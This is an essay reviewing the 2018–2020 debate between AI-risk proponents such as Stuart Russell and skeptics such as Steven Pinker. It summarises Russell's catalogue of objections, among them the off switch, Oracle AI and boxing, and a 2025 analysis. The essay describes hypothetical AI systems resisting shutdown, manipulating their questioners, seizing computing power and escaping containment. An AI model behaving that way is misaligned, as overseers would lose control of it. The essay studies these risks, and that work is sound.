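# How AI risk proponents answered the skeptical AI books of 2018–2019

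## The skeptical books and the people who answered them

During the 2010s, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and a number of computer scientists warned that machines more capable than people might one day slip out of human control. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2018 and 2019, the psychologist Steven Pinker and several other writers argued in popular books that people had little reason to worry about such machines. Those who took the warning seriously replied, mostly to Pinker, in blog reviews, an angry article for *Salon*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and finally a recorded conversation between Russell and Pinker.

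The two camps are loose groups. The proponents are writers and researchers who think advanced AI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They also think work on this risk should start early. The skeptics think the risk is negligible, incoherent or too remote to deserve attention now. Belonging to either camp doesn't determine someone's view of AI in general. Russell, a proponent, has spent his career building AI, and some skeptics harshly criticize the systems that companies already sell.

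### The argument in dispute

The proponents' case comes in four steps.

1. Machines may come to outperform people. A superintelligence is a machine that makes better decisions than humans across nearly all the domains that matter. Gorillas now survive largely at the discretion of a cleverer species, so Russell gave the name "gorilla problem" to the question whether humans can keep control over machines more intelligent than themselves.

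2. Such machines will pursue the objectives that people give them. Engineers already build AI this way: somebody writes down a goal, a reward or a cost, and the program searches for the actions that score best. Russell calls this the standard model, a machine that optimizes a fixed objective supplied by people. Extra intelligence does not repair a bad objective if Bostrom is right that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. A chess program that improves at chess doesn't start to care whether its opponent enjoys the game.

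3. People can't state their objectives completely. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that, and lost his food and his family. The King Midas problem is Russell's name for the harm done when a machine achieves exactly the objective it was given and the objective left something out. In a stock example, the operators of a dam ask a machine for a steady water level and nothing else, and it floods a town that nobody thought to mention.

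4. A capable machine may resist correction. If its operators switch it off or rewrite its objective, it will fail at the objective it has now. Staying switched on therefore helps with nearly any objective, which makes it an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with its other goals. Nobody has to program in a fear of death.

The danger comes from engineers continuing to build AI as they do now, and it doesn't require a machine that hates anyone. Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that AI research could end in catastrophe if it succeeds "in its current form". He proposes replacing the standard model, which he calls bad engineering.

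The steps also call for different kinds of evidence. The first is a forecast about technology. The second describes a habit of engineers, which they could change. The third concerns the limits of human foresight, and the fourth is an argument about planning that researchers can formalize mathematically or test on real systems. Someone can accept three of the steps and still reject the other, and the skeptics did not all reject the same one.

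### Five books

*Enlightenment Now* came out in February 2018. Pinker, a professor at Harvard, fills most of it with graphs of falling poverty, disease and violence. He discusses AI in a few pages of the chapter "Existential Threats", where he argues that the fear of superintelligence is based on a muddled idea of intelligence and that the disaster scenarios are self-refuting.

*We're told to fear robots*, adapted from the book for the spring 2018 issue of Popular Science, presents the argument in Pinker's own words. He disputes the first step by calling intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", a collection of separate skills for separate problems, so he doubts that a machine could have superhuman intelligence in general. He disputes the third by arguing that any machine smart enough to rewire human brains would be smart enough to understand what its instructions meant. He also expects engineers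 to build AI gradually and test it before putting it to use, as they do with everything else. Elsewhere he calls such habits the "culture of safety", and he expects them to remove the serious risks.

Pinker and Bostrom agree on one point. Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is nearly the orthogonality thesis. He finds this reassuring because a clever machine need not want to rule, but it also need not want to spare anyone, which is why the same idea alarms proponents.

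The authors of the other four books spend less time on the end of the world:

- Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, writes in *AI Superpowers* (2018) mainly about Chinese and American rivalry and about lost jobs, and he thinks human-level AI must wait for scientific breakthroughs that nobody can schedule.
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, argue in *Rebooting AI* (2019) that unreliable machines without common sense are a more pressing danger than superintelligent ones.
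- Melanie Mitchell, also a computer scientist, puts superintelligence far down the list of near-term worries in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019).
- Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who blogs about the comic failures of neural networks, argues in *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019) that the trouble with AI is that it isn't smart enough.

These skeptics are milder than Pinker, who calls the concept of artificial general intelligence, a machine as versatile as a person, "barely coherent". Their objections are mostly about how soon such a machine could arrive and which harms deserve attention first. Pinker cited two of them, Marcus and Davis, in his January 2019 essay *Enlightenment Wars*, using their forthcoming book to support the view that the neural networks behind AI's recent successes had hit a wall.

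But an obstacle facing one technique bears on the first step, and mainly on when it will happen. A reader could accept everything these authors wrote about the systems of 2019 and still believe the other three steps. Shane's material even gives some support to the third step, because many of her funniest examples are programs that did what their designers had asked for rather than what the designers wanted.

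### The replies, 2018 to 2020

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist in Austin whom Pinker had consulted while writing the book, posted his *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* on 22 March 2018. He recommended the book warmly but objected to its pages on AI. In *Book review*, the writer Calum Chace also found a "blind spot" about AI risk but otherwise thought the book valuable.

Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres and studies threats to human survival, was much less friendly. Torres wrote a long critique of just a few pages of Pinker's chapter. It reached the forum of the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of whom rank AI among the most important problems. Commenters in the thread, *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, agreed that the chapter was poor, but some wanted a shorter,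 calmer reply that might persuade Pinker himself, whom they regarded as largely on their side.

The quarrel peaked over six days in January 2019. Why Evolution Is True's *Pinker responds to the critics of "Enlightenment Now"* (2019) reported on the 24th that Pinker had published his *Enlightenment Wars* essay in the online magazine *Quillette* to mark the paperback. In it he dismissed the idea of a machine that displaces humanity as "a sci-fi fantasy". Two days later, Torres (2019) published a short version of the critique in *Salon*, titled *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, which accused Pinker of misusing quotations and misunderstanding the case for concern.

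On the 28th, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström published *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), which referred readers to Torres's article. He wrote as a disappointed admirer of Pinker's earlier books. The next day, the biologist Jerry Coyne published an email from Pinker on his blog under the title *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Pinker complained that Torres had appealed to authority instead of defending the argument, and suggested that Torres had a career to protect.

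Russell's *Human Compatible* followed in October 2019. In its sixth chapter, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", he surveys the objections he had met and answers each one. He adapted material from the book for that month's issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

Russell was hard to dismiss as an outsider frightened by a technology he didn't understand, because he is a professor at Berkeley and wrote, with Peter Norvig, the field's leading textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. His book on AI risk was also partly a criticism of his own earlier work, since he and Norvig had taught the standard model to students through three editions of the textbook.

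On 30 January 2020, Scott Alexander reviewed *Human Compatible* on Slate Star Codex. Because the book is by a proponent, his review answers the skeptics only indirectly. He thought the book was important partly because it existed, as proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about. Alexander was himself influential. The blogger titotal, in *The walled marketplace of ideas*, counts him as one of the two leading figures of the rationalist movement, an online community devoted to better reasoning. AI risk has long been a central subject there.

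Pinker and Russell, the main figures in the dispute, finally talked to each other in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), an episode of the Future of Life Institute's AI Alignment Podcast published on 15 June. Lucas Perry hosted, and the institute published an edited transcript with the recording. The institute was not a neutral host, since Pinker had listed it in *Enlightenment Now* among the organizations that rich donors had funded to discover new existential threats.

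The recording runs for nearly two hours, and existential risk takes up roughly the last forty minutes. Before that, the two men agreed about a great deal. They traced the idea of reasoning as computation back through Hobbes and Aristotle, and both were irritated by researchers who thought deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was all that AI needed. Russell thought the field would "hit a wall" unless it brought back its older ideas about reasoning and knowledge. Pinker replied that in some ways it already had.

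Perry then asked whether people would build superintelligence and whether it would threaten humanity. Pinker explained his doubts at length, Russell answered, and the two argued back and forth. The conversation is useful despite being informal, because each man could object immediately when he thought the other had misdescribed his view, and both did.

### Who answered whom

The people who answered the skeptical books differed in their views and approach, so one person's bad argument shouldn't be held against the others. Aaronson wrote that he strongly disagreed with the people around him who considered AI the most pressing problem facing humanity. He thought AI could be a threat, but that more prosaic things would destroy us first. Russell told Pinker that he expected superintelligence later than most AI experts did. Torres called for readers to comb *Enlightenment Now* for errors that Pinker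 had "perhaps intentionally concealed"; Aaronson suggested nothing similar in his review. Torres later became a prominent critic of effective altruism.

The replies were also lopsided, since Aaronson, Chace, Torres and Häggström all wrote about Pinker. In his magazine article, Russell responded to Pinker, the technology writer Kevin Kelly and several AI researchers and executives, but he did not name Marcus, Davis, Mitchell, Shane or Lee, who wrote the other four books. *Rebooting AI* appeared a few weeks before *Human Compatible*, and Mitchell's and Shane's books appeared within weeks after it, so Russell could hardly have answered them. Lee's book had been out for a year, but it was mostly about something else.

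Even Pinker's critics were sometimes answering work older than *Enlightenment Now*. Russell quotes his claim that people who fear AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. The passage dates from Pinker's contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), three years before the book.

Pinker was still the natural target because he had a very large audience (Bill Gates called *Enlightenment Now* his new favorite book of all time) and had said outright that the proponents were confused. The other authors had mostly said that the proponents were worrying too early. That charge needs a separate answer, and Russell gave one in reply to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, arguing that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on how far off the problem is. That reply would also work against Lee or Mitchell,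 but it doesn't show that they were wrong about the machines of 2019.

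## Russell's catalogue of objections

Russell (2019) responded to about a dozen opponents, including Pinker, in one 26-page chapter of *Human Compatible*. He had noticed that technical audiences respond to the subject of AI risk with "But, but, but", and he sorted the objections into three kinds.

- Some people deny that there is a problem. They argue that intelligence is too complicated to rank, that superhuman AI is impossible, that it is too soon to worry, or that the real experts aren't worried.
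- Others accept the problem but deflect attention from it. They argue that nobody can control research, that critics forget the benefits of AI, or that talking about the risks does harm.
- Others again offer an instant solution, such as switching the machine off, sealing it in a box, working in a team with it, merging with it, or leaving human-like goals out of it.

Russell wrote that he had yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that poorly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk. How informative this is depends on whose objections he collected.

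### Denial

Russell begins with five arguments from well-known AI researchers, under the heading "Instantly regrettable remarks". He withholds their names because people whose life's work seems to be under threat may say things they would later want to take back. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over the world. Another is that horses are stronger than people, yet nobody demands a proof that horses are safe. A third is that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so, by induction, no machine ever will.

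Russell answers each in a sentence or two. He says that arithmetic ability and physical strength aren't intelligence, and that neither enables its owner to take over anything. He answers the inductive argument by pointing out that anything that happens for the first time has never happened before. Another argument is that intelligence can't be infinite, and he replies that a machine needn't be infinitely intelligent to be dangerous. The other is that nobody worries about black holes appearing near the Earth. He replies that if most physicists were trying to make black holes there, people would ask them whether it was safe.

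These answers are right, and Russell calls them unnecessary. But the remarks are poor evidence of what skeptics believe. Russell says in his magazine version that he read or heard dozens like them in articles and at conferences, but he doesn't name who made them, so nobody can check whether a given remark was a considered view or a quip. Only the induction resembles a sound argument, since a long safety record is usually some evidence of safety. This record is weak evidence because none of the machines in it was superintelligent.

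Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made a more serious argument in 2017. He wrote that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Russell agrees that intelligence has many dimensions, that it makes no sense to rank Google's search engine against AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and that talk of "machine IQ" is misleading. But he points out that a machine could surpass people on every dimension that matters. His second answer doesn't require machines to do that. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's standard humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it.

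The chimpanzee example is enough to refute Kelly's objection. One species can hold power over another without being better at every mental task, so the lack of a single scale of intelligence doesn't protect anyone. The example doesn't show which abilities give a species that power, or whether engineers can build them.

The chimpanzee example also doesn't answer Pinker's point that a clever machine need not want to rule. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker traced the human wish to dominate to the competition of natural selection, and a designed machine has no such history. To answer this point, Russell needs the argument about instrumental goals, which he makes near the end of the chapter.

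Russell next criticizes a 2016 report that a panel of distinguished researchers wrote for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term project at Stanford. Unlike in the movies, the panel wrote, "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible." Russell was astonished, and compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The panel gave no evidence, and he doubts that there could be any, because it would have to show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

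Russell reads his opponents uncharitably here. They wrote "probably" and were contrasting real AI with films, so someone could fairly read the sentence as a throwaway remark about Hollywood. He treats it as a claim that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible, although he restores the "probably" in an endnote. He was still right to ask for evidence, because a reassuring line in an official report will reach many people who can't judge it.

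In 2014, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that every new technology frightens people because they don't know what it will do to them. His examples ranged from weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms to people who now fear killer robots. Russell takes this as a charge of Luddism, a term that comes from the English weavers who protested against machinery in the early nineteenth century. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, made the charge explicitly when it gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI.

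Russell answers the charge of Luddism by pointing out that the people who had raised concerns included Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Marvin Minsky and Bill Gates, who are hardly enemies of technology. He compares the charge to calling nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control the reaction. He also looked into a 2015 article in *Popular Science* that claimed real AI researchers weren't worried. All four researchers its writer had interviewed had said that the long-term safety of AI was an important issue.

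Russell rebuts Etzioni, who had blamed the fear on ignorance, by citing famous people who share it. Their concern doesn't show that the fear is justified, and Russell doesn't claim it does. He is less careful about motives. He calls the appeal to expertise an ad hominem argument, one that attacks the speaker instead of the claim. Yet he has just attributed the AI100 panel's sentence to tribalism and a natural wish to make the gorilla problem go away, although he answered the panel's claim first.

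### Deflection

Many people who hear about risks from AI assume that somebody wants to ban research, and they object that a ban is impossible. Russell answers that discussions of the King Midas problem are generally about designing machines differently. He adds that scientists have sometimes held back from a line of research. Biologists in the 1970s suspended some gene-splicing experiments until they had agreed on safety guidelines, and more than fifty countries later prohibited inheritable changes to the human genome.

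Russell half agrees with the skeptics on this objection, though Alexander, in his admiring review on Slate Star Codex, counts it among Russell's neat refutations. Russell calls the lesson "mixed" because editing human embryos takes specialized equipment and falls within a branch of medicine that regulators already watch closely, whereas nobody, as far as he knew, had come up with a plausible rule for curtailing research on general-purpose AI.

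Another deflection is to point to AI's benefits. Etzioni complained in 2016 that gloomy predictions often leave out the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, in a public exchange with Elon Musk, said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. Russell replies that if AI promised no benefits, nobody would pay for the research and there would be no danger to discuss. He adds that if the risks come true there will be no benefits, which is roughly what happened with nuclear power in several countries after its accidents.

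Both points are sound, but they don't address how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, which Zuckerberg's remark raises. If caution delays a car that would have saved lives, some people die because of that caution. Russell can pass over this question because he is asking for a different design rather than a slower pace, but only if the redesign takes little extra time, and he gives no estimate.

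The last deflection Russell describes is to keep quiet about the risks. Robert Atkinson, the director of the think tank behind the Luddite Award, suggested in a 2015 debate that talking about them would probably reduce funding for AI. Russell replies that if nobody knew about the risks, nobody would fund work on reducing them either. He also warns about tribalism. When he visited Downing Street in 2016, the British prime minister's advisers feared that AI would divide people as genetically modified food had in Europe, into opposing camps with little useful discussion between them.

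### Instant solutions and the sealed machine

Russell treats most of the instant solutions briefly. He argues that an off switch won't help if the machine has foreseen its use, and that leaving out human-like drives won't help if the machine acquires them anyway as instrumental goals. David Kenny of IBM assured the US Congress in 2017 that AI was meant to augment human intelligence, and others praise human–machine teams. Russell likes such teams, but they fail when their members want different things, so the original problem of aligning the machine's goals with people's remains. Ray Kurzweil looks forward to merging with machines, and Musk wants to merge in self-defense. Russell doesn't rule it out, since the brain adapts well to implants, but he suspects people have made a mistake if they need brain surgery to survive their own technology.

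Russell takes one of these proposals, Oracle AI, much more seriously. An Oracle AI can read everything humans have recorded but can act on the world only by answering questions with yes, no, or a probability. It couldn't drive a car or run a company, but people could ask it whether an infection causes Alzheimer's disease, and the answer would be very valuable.

A machine confined to answering questions would still learn about its surroundings, including the computers it runs on and the people who question it. If its objective is to give accurate answers quickly, it has a reason to seize more computing power and to influence the questioners so that they ask only easy questions. Nobody has yet built a firewall that reliably stops ordinary human intruders, let alone a superintelligent machine.

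Russell suggests a partial remedy: engineers could restrict the machine to conclusions that follow from its information by logic or the rules of probability, and prove mathematically that it obeys this restriction. It then couldn't lie to manipulate anyone. But the proof wouldn't cover the process that chooses which of the countless possible calculations to do next, and a process that must reach strong conclusions quickly still benefits from extra hardware and from its own survival.

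Even so, Russell would fall back on an Oracle in an emergency. At a 2018 workshop held by his research center at Berkeley, participants had to say what they would do if they knew that superintelligent AI was less than ten years away. Russell said he would persuade developers to hold off on machines that choose their own actions in the world and to build an Oracle instead. He thought they might agree because an Oracle would still be worth trillions of dollars, and he thought researchers had a better chance of making it safe in time.

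Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, thought a better objection to boxes was that almost everybody in the future Russell describes uses AI for almost everything. Keeping all those systems in boxes would be like keeping electricity in a box. This is a strong objection to boxing AI permanently, but a weaker one to the emergency plan, which has to restrain only the few developers closest to superintelligence, and only until somebody finds something better.

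### Whose objections they were

According to the chapter's notes, Russell was mostly answering arguments that predate the 2018–2019 books. Etzioni's two articles date from 2014 and 2016, the AI100 report from 2016, and the remarks by Andrew Ng and by Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, from 2015. Kelly, Kenny, Zuckerberg and the roboticist Rodney Brooks all spoke or wrote in 2017. Of the current arguments Russell rejects, only Pinker's later essay appeared after 2017. The list also has more headings than opponents. Russell uses the AI100 report as an example of three different errors, and Etzioni and Kenny each appear twice.

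As in the magazine version, Pinker is the only author of the five skeptical books whom Russell answers. The chapter quotes him from the 2019 essay and from *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the Edge piece with the alpha-male remark, but not from *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker reused his material, though. The "contraption of gadgets" and the machine too brilliant to misunderstand its orders appear in both the 2019 essay and the magazine adaptation of the book, so an answer to one is mostly an answer to the other. Kelly and Pinker remained Russell's standard opponents after publication. The notes to Skeptic's *Michael Shermer with Stuart Russell*, a podcast recorded in February 2020, list his response to those two and to no other skeptic.

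Russell quotes Pinker's 2019 essay accurately but gets one paraphrase wrong. He lists Pinker among those who argue for silence, as someone who finds it inappropriate and counterproductive to call attention to the risks. In the essay, Pinker calls the dangers chimerical and accuses the "tech prophets" of ignoring a century of progress in safety, but he doesn't ask them to keep quiet about AI. He comes closest when he complains that scares about suitcase bombs and home-made bioweapons lead governments to adopt useless surveillance.

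Russell's chapter also doesn't address two of the essay's better arguments. Pinker argues that a machine can't learn about the world merely by computing faster, because it has to test its explanations against physical events, which faster computing doesn't speed up. He adds that a machine trying to improve itself would depend on people to build its processors, infrastructure and robots. If he is right, people would have more time to notice and correct a mistake.

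One of the most interesting doubts in *Human Compatible* appears in the chapter before the one on skeptics. There Russell discusses the intelligence explosion, the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine able to design better machines would set off a runaway process. Russell admits that the process might fizzle out. Suppose a 16 percent gain in intelligence lets the machine find a further gain of only 8 percent, then 4 percent, halving each time. Multiplied together (1.16 × 1.08 × 1.04 × …), these gains level off at about 36 percent above the machine's starting point. Russell says there is no obvious way to prove that an explosion must occur. He treats this doubt much more patiently than the objections about calculators and horses, but he doesn't credit any of the skeptics with it.

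The selection does favor weak objections, openly so in the opening pages. Alexander noticed this too and didn't mind, because he thought the arguments deserved contempt. A better defense is that eminent people were offering poor arguments to large audiences, and in Kenny's case to Congress, so somebody needed to reply. The chapter is therefore a useful record of the public debate between 2014 and 2017, but it doesn't test the best case a skeptic could make.

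### Who has to prove what

Russell ends by saying that the skeptics have failed to explain why superintelligent machines "will necessarily remain under human control" and have not even tried to explain why such machines will never exist.

Russell's second charge doesn't fit his own chapter. He says there that several philosophers had revived old arguments for impossibility to show that humanity has nothing to fear, and his notes cite Luciano Floridi and John Searle. Floridi relied on the incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Searle relied on his Chinese room, a thought experiment meant to show that manipulating symbols by rules isn't understanding. Russell may well be right that these arguments fail, but Floridi and Searle did try to argue for impossibility.

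The first charge demands too much of skeptics. Russell defines them as people who think the risk is negligible, and someone can think that without believing that a safe outcome is *necessary*. People can think the risk of their house burning down tonight is negligible, though few could prove that it won't.

In his answer about black holes, Russell argues that people who set out to make something that could end the human race should have to show that it's safe. That is a good reason to ask more of developers than of people who worry about the risk, but the duty arises only once there is some reason to suspect danger. Otherwise anyone could stop any technology by imagining a catastrophe. Russell thinks his account of fixed objectives and instrumental goals supplies that reason, while Pinker thinks the account is confused, so the burden of proof can't settle their disagreement. The skeptics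 should answer Russell's positive argument if it is plausible, but he can't make it plausible by refuting bad objections.

Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, defended the chapter's harsh tone by noting that Russell argues for "a much weaker proposition" than the ones Bostrom focuses on. Russell doesn't assume a sudden takeoff or swarms of tiny robots. On Alexander's reading, Russell claims only that machines will eventually become smarter than humans if technology keeps advancing, and that maybe we should worry about this.

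Such a modest claim is very hard to refute, which helps explain why the objections look so feeble. It is also too modest to divide the two camps, since Mitchell or Lee could accept it and still think other harms come first. Russell himself makes a similar point by quoting a joke of Alexander's, in which the skeptics want a few bright people to start on the problem without any panic, while the believers want to avoid panic and have a few bright people start on the problem.

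But Russell makes stronger claims in the rest of the book. He writes that machines gathering resources without limit seem bound to come into conflict with humans, and that if we were handed a finished superintelligence and asked to control it, "we would be toast". Winning the argument over the modest claim doesn't prove these, because they also need the case about goals and control that the catalogue mostly takes for granted.

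### The popular objections in 2025

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues took three arguments that were common in the media, wrote each one as numbered premises with a conclusion, and asked which premises hold. They say they are reconstructing lines of thought, not the full views of particular critics. They aren't neutral, since Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, but a reader who disagrees with them can see exactly where.

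The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from the harms AI already does. Russell's chapter doesn't really answer it. He mentions people who think something else is more important, but under that heading he discusses only AI's benefits. The distraction argument is also the objection closest to the other skeptical books of 2018 and 2019, and Swoboda and colleagues quote Mitchell making it in a 2024 interview.

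They find little evidence for it. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains that better than fear of extinction does. California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They concede that some trade-offs are real, because cleaning biased training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover. Their evidence shows that politicians and the public still paid attention to present harms, but not how much attention those harms would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction.

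The argument from human frailty is that AI becomes dangerous only through human recklessness, ignorance or malice, so society can address those and needn't study rogue superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this claim is either doubtful or empty. Researchers working separately might together create a danger even if none of them is careless. If the skeptic counts this as frailty too, then so is every technological accident, and the advice to reduce frailty is too vague to act on. Finding out which frailties matter may require studying the scenarios the skeptic wants to ignore.

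Pinker gives the shortest version of the checkpoints argument when he writes that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is "Don't build one." Other critics add later checkpoints, where people could refuse the machine resources, a fully automated economy or access to weapons, or shut it down as a last resort. Swoboda and colleagues reject these later checkpoints. They argue that a superintelligence would be better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, and would have prepared for each one. This follows easily from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which they adopt, but it won't persuade Pinker, who doubts that anything could ever meet that definition.

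Swoboda and colleagues have more hope for the first checkpoint, but it works only if developers can recognize a dangerous machine before they finish it and all of them then refrain from completing it. Russell and Pinker are closer on this point than either admits. Russell's answer at the 2018 workshop was also not to build the dangerous kind, but he expected to have to persuade developers. Swoboda and colleagues are pessimistic about that because no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. But the letter asked companies to stop, whereas Russell's plan would have let them build and sell an Oracle.

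## Did the skeptics describe the risk argument correctly?

Russell thought Pinker was arguing against a view that nobody holds. In a conversation that the Future of Life Institute published in June 2020, he accused Pinker of "putting up one straw man after another". Pinker replied that he had taken care not to. One of his examples, a machine that gives people tumors because its goal is to cure cancer, came from Russell's own book.

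The dispute is largely about who wrote what and when, so readers can check most of it. Pinker and other skeptics said that the fear of superintelligence comes from films, credits machines with a lust for power, assumes a machine with one crude goal, and assumes that superintelligence is imminent. Each description should be compared with what proponents had published by the time the skeptic wrote. *Human Compatible* came out twenty months after *Enlightenment Now*, so Pinker couldn't have taken it into account in 2018, though he could in 2020.

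### Terminator films

In his Popular Science adaptation, Pinker wrote that people sometimes call the feared disaster the "Robopocalypse" and commonly illustrate it with stills from the *Terminator* movies. That is a fair remark about the pictures, but he also suggests that the worry itself is a kind of fiction. He writes that when evil robots began to seem "too kitschy to take seriously", the people who warn of catastrophe found a new storyline, about a machine that carries out its orders too literally. Two other skeptics, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, made the same association in the title of their 2019 article, "Don't Fear the Terminator".

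The worry about literal-minded machines is older than *The Terminator*, which came out in 1984. In his 2019 essay, Pinker himself quotes a warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, from a book first published in 1950, that a learning machine, like a genie, would "in no way be obliged to make such decisions as we should have made". Yet a few pages after crediting Wiener with the idea, Pinker calls the literal-minded machine the "newer AI threat".

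Proponents had also objected for years to comparisons with the films. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained in a 2007 essay that people responded to talk of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and he called it a fallacy to generalize from fiction. Torres wrote in *Salon* that no serious AI expert fears a robot uprising and that the experts' real worry is losing control of very capable software.

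Russell has complained that journalists illustrate his warnings about autonomous weapons with pictures of the Terminator. These weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision and don't need to be superintelligent, so his complaint isn't direct evidence of how the press covered this dispute. Pinker was right about the illustrations, but wrong if he meant that the risk argument grew out of the films.

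### The will to power

In the 2015 Edge piece with the alpha-male remark, Pinker wrote that people who fear AI expect clever robots to want to depose their masters. He found it telling that these "techno-prophets" never imagined AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone. In *Enlightenment Now* he traced this idea of AI to "a Nietzschean will to power".

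The published argument was about instrumental goals. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, without special precautions by its designers, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, because both would help it win games. Yudkowsky wrote in the same year that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because it had another use for their atoms. Bostrom gave the idea of instrumental goals a chapter in *Superintelligence*. If they are right, even a machine with a gentle temperament could be dangerous.

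Pinker already knew some of this in 2015. In the paragraph before the alpha-male remark, he describes the worry that a machine would be so clever at pursuing one of its goals, such as "commandeering energy", that it would trample on others, such as human safety. That is close to Omohundro's point, and it doesn't require a machine that wants to dominate. Pinker answers that AI progresses slowly enough for engineers to add safeguards. He then asks why a machine would want to disable them, and he himself introduces domination as the motive.

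He described the argument more accurately in 2020, when he told Russell he knew that some people expect a machine to protect itself as a means to its other goals. He thought this reasoning was fallacious, but he was addressing the right argument.

Some proponents had encouraged the misreading. Elon Musk told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", and a demon has a will of its own and bad intentions. Russell's examples in the 2020 conversation were more sober, but most of them involved rivals. He again mentioned chimpanzees, along with the Iraqi army in the first Gulf War, which couldn't keep up with the speed of American decisions, and a human chief executive competing with a company run by AI. Pinker objected that such comparisons assume the smarter side will compete with the other, which is the point in dispute. He was right, because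 the examples show what superior planning can do to an opponent but give no reason to expect that the machine will be an opponent.

Comparisons with extinct animals are less open to this objection than Pinker thought. He mentioned the dodo as a typical case of the dominance story, but sailors had no wish to rule over dodos. They ate some, cut down forest, and brought rats and pigs that ate the eggs. The birds died out largely as a side effect, which is much closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind.

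Russell told Pinker that he knew of no "serious thinkers" concerned with existential risk who believed a will to dominance was the problem. He was right about the main theoretical texts, but by specifying "serious" thinkers he could leave out Musk, whose warnings reached far more people than Omohundro's paper. Pinker's description is therefore wrong about the theory but fits some of the publicity.

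### One crude goal

Pinker's next charge has more textual support. He said in 2020 that the disaster scenarios assume engineers would give an intelligent machine "a single goal", which they don't do even with stupid machines. A car, for example, has to travel quickly, but it also has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. In *Enlightenment Now* he listed the scenarios he meant and said he was not making them up. They include the dam that floods a town, a machine that turns the universe into paperclips, and others that make people happy by putting them on dopamine drips or by covering the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

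Bostrom introduced the paperclip machine in a 2003 paper, and the smiley-face example comes from Yudkowsky. But Bostrom never offered the paperclips as a forecast. Russell called the example a philosophical thought experiment and said that Bostrom didn't consider it one of the likelier ways for humanity to end. The machine's goal is deliberately trivial, so that nobody can blame the disaster on a wicked designer or a sinister purpose. Bostrom also varied the example in *Superintelligence*, as philosophers do with thought experiments. He asked what would happen if the machine had to make only a million paperclips, and argued that it might still seize resources to become more and more certain that it had counted correctly.

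Pinker is right that nobody would build the paperclip machine, but this doesn't refute the thought experiment, which Bostrom used to illustrate how hard it is to foresee what an innocent-looking goal will lead to. Russell compared him with the philosopher G. E. Moore, who considered a world that maximizes pleasure when he objected to the theory that goodness is just pleasure. People don't call Moore naive for this, because he was testing a definition.

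Proponents had also published a version of the argument in which the machine has many goals, which Russell stated in a 2014 comment on Edge. Suppose that *n* variables describe the world and the machine's objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The machine will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because it loses nothing by doing so and may gain a little on the *k* that count. If a factory's objective covers cost and accidents but not the river, and dumping waste saves even a little money, the best plan under that objective is to dump all of it. The argument is the same whether *k* is two or two thousand. Russell repeated the point to Pinker in 2020, saying that however many goals a machine has, they amount to one ranking of possible futures. Designers could list a thousand things that people care about and still forget the color of the sky,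 because nobody has yet had to argue about changing it.

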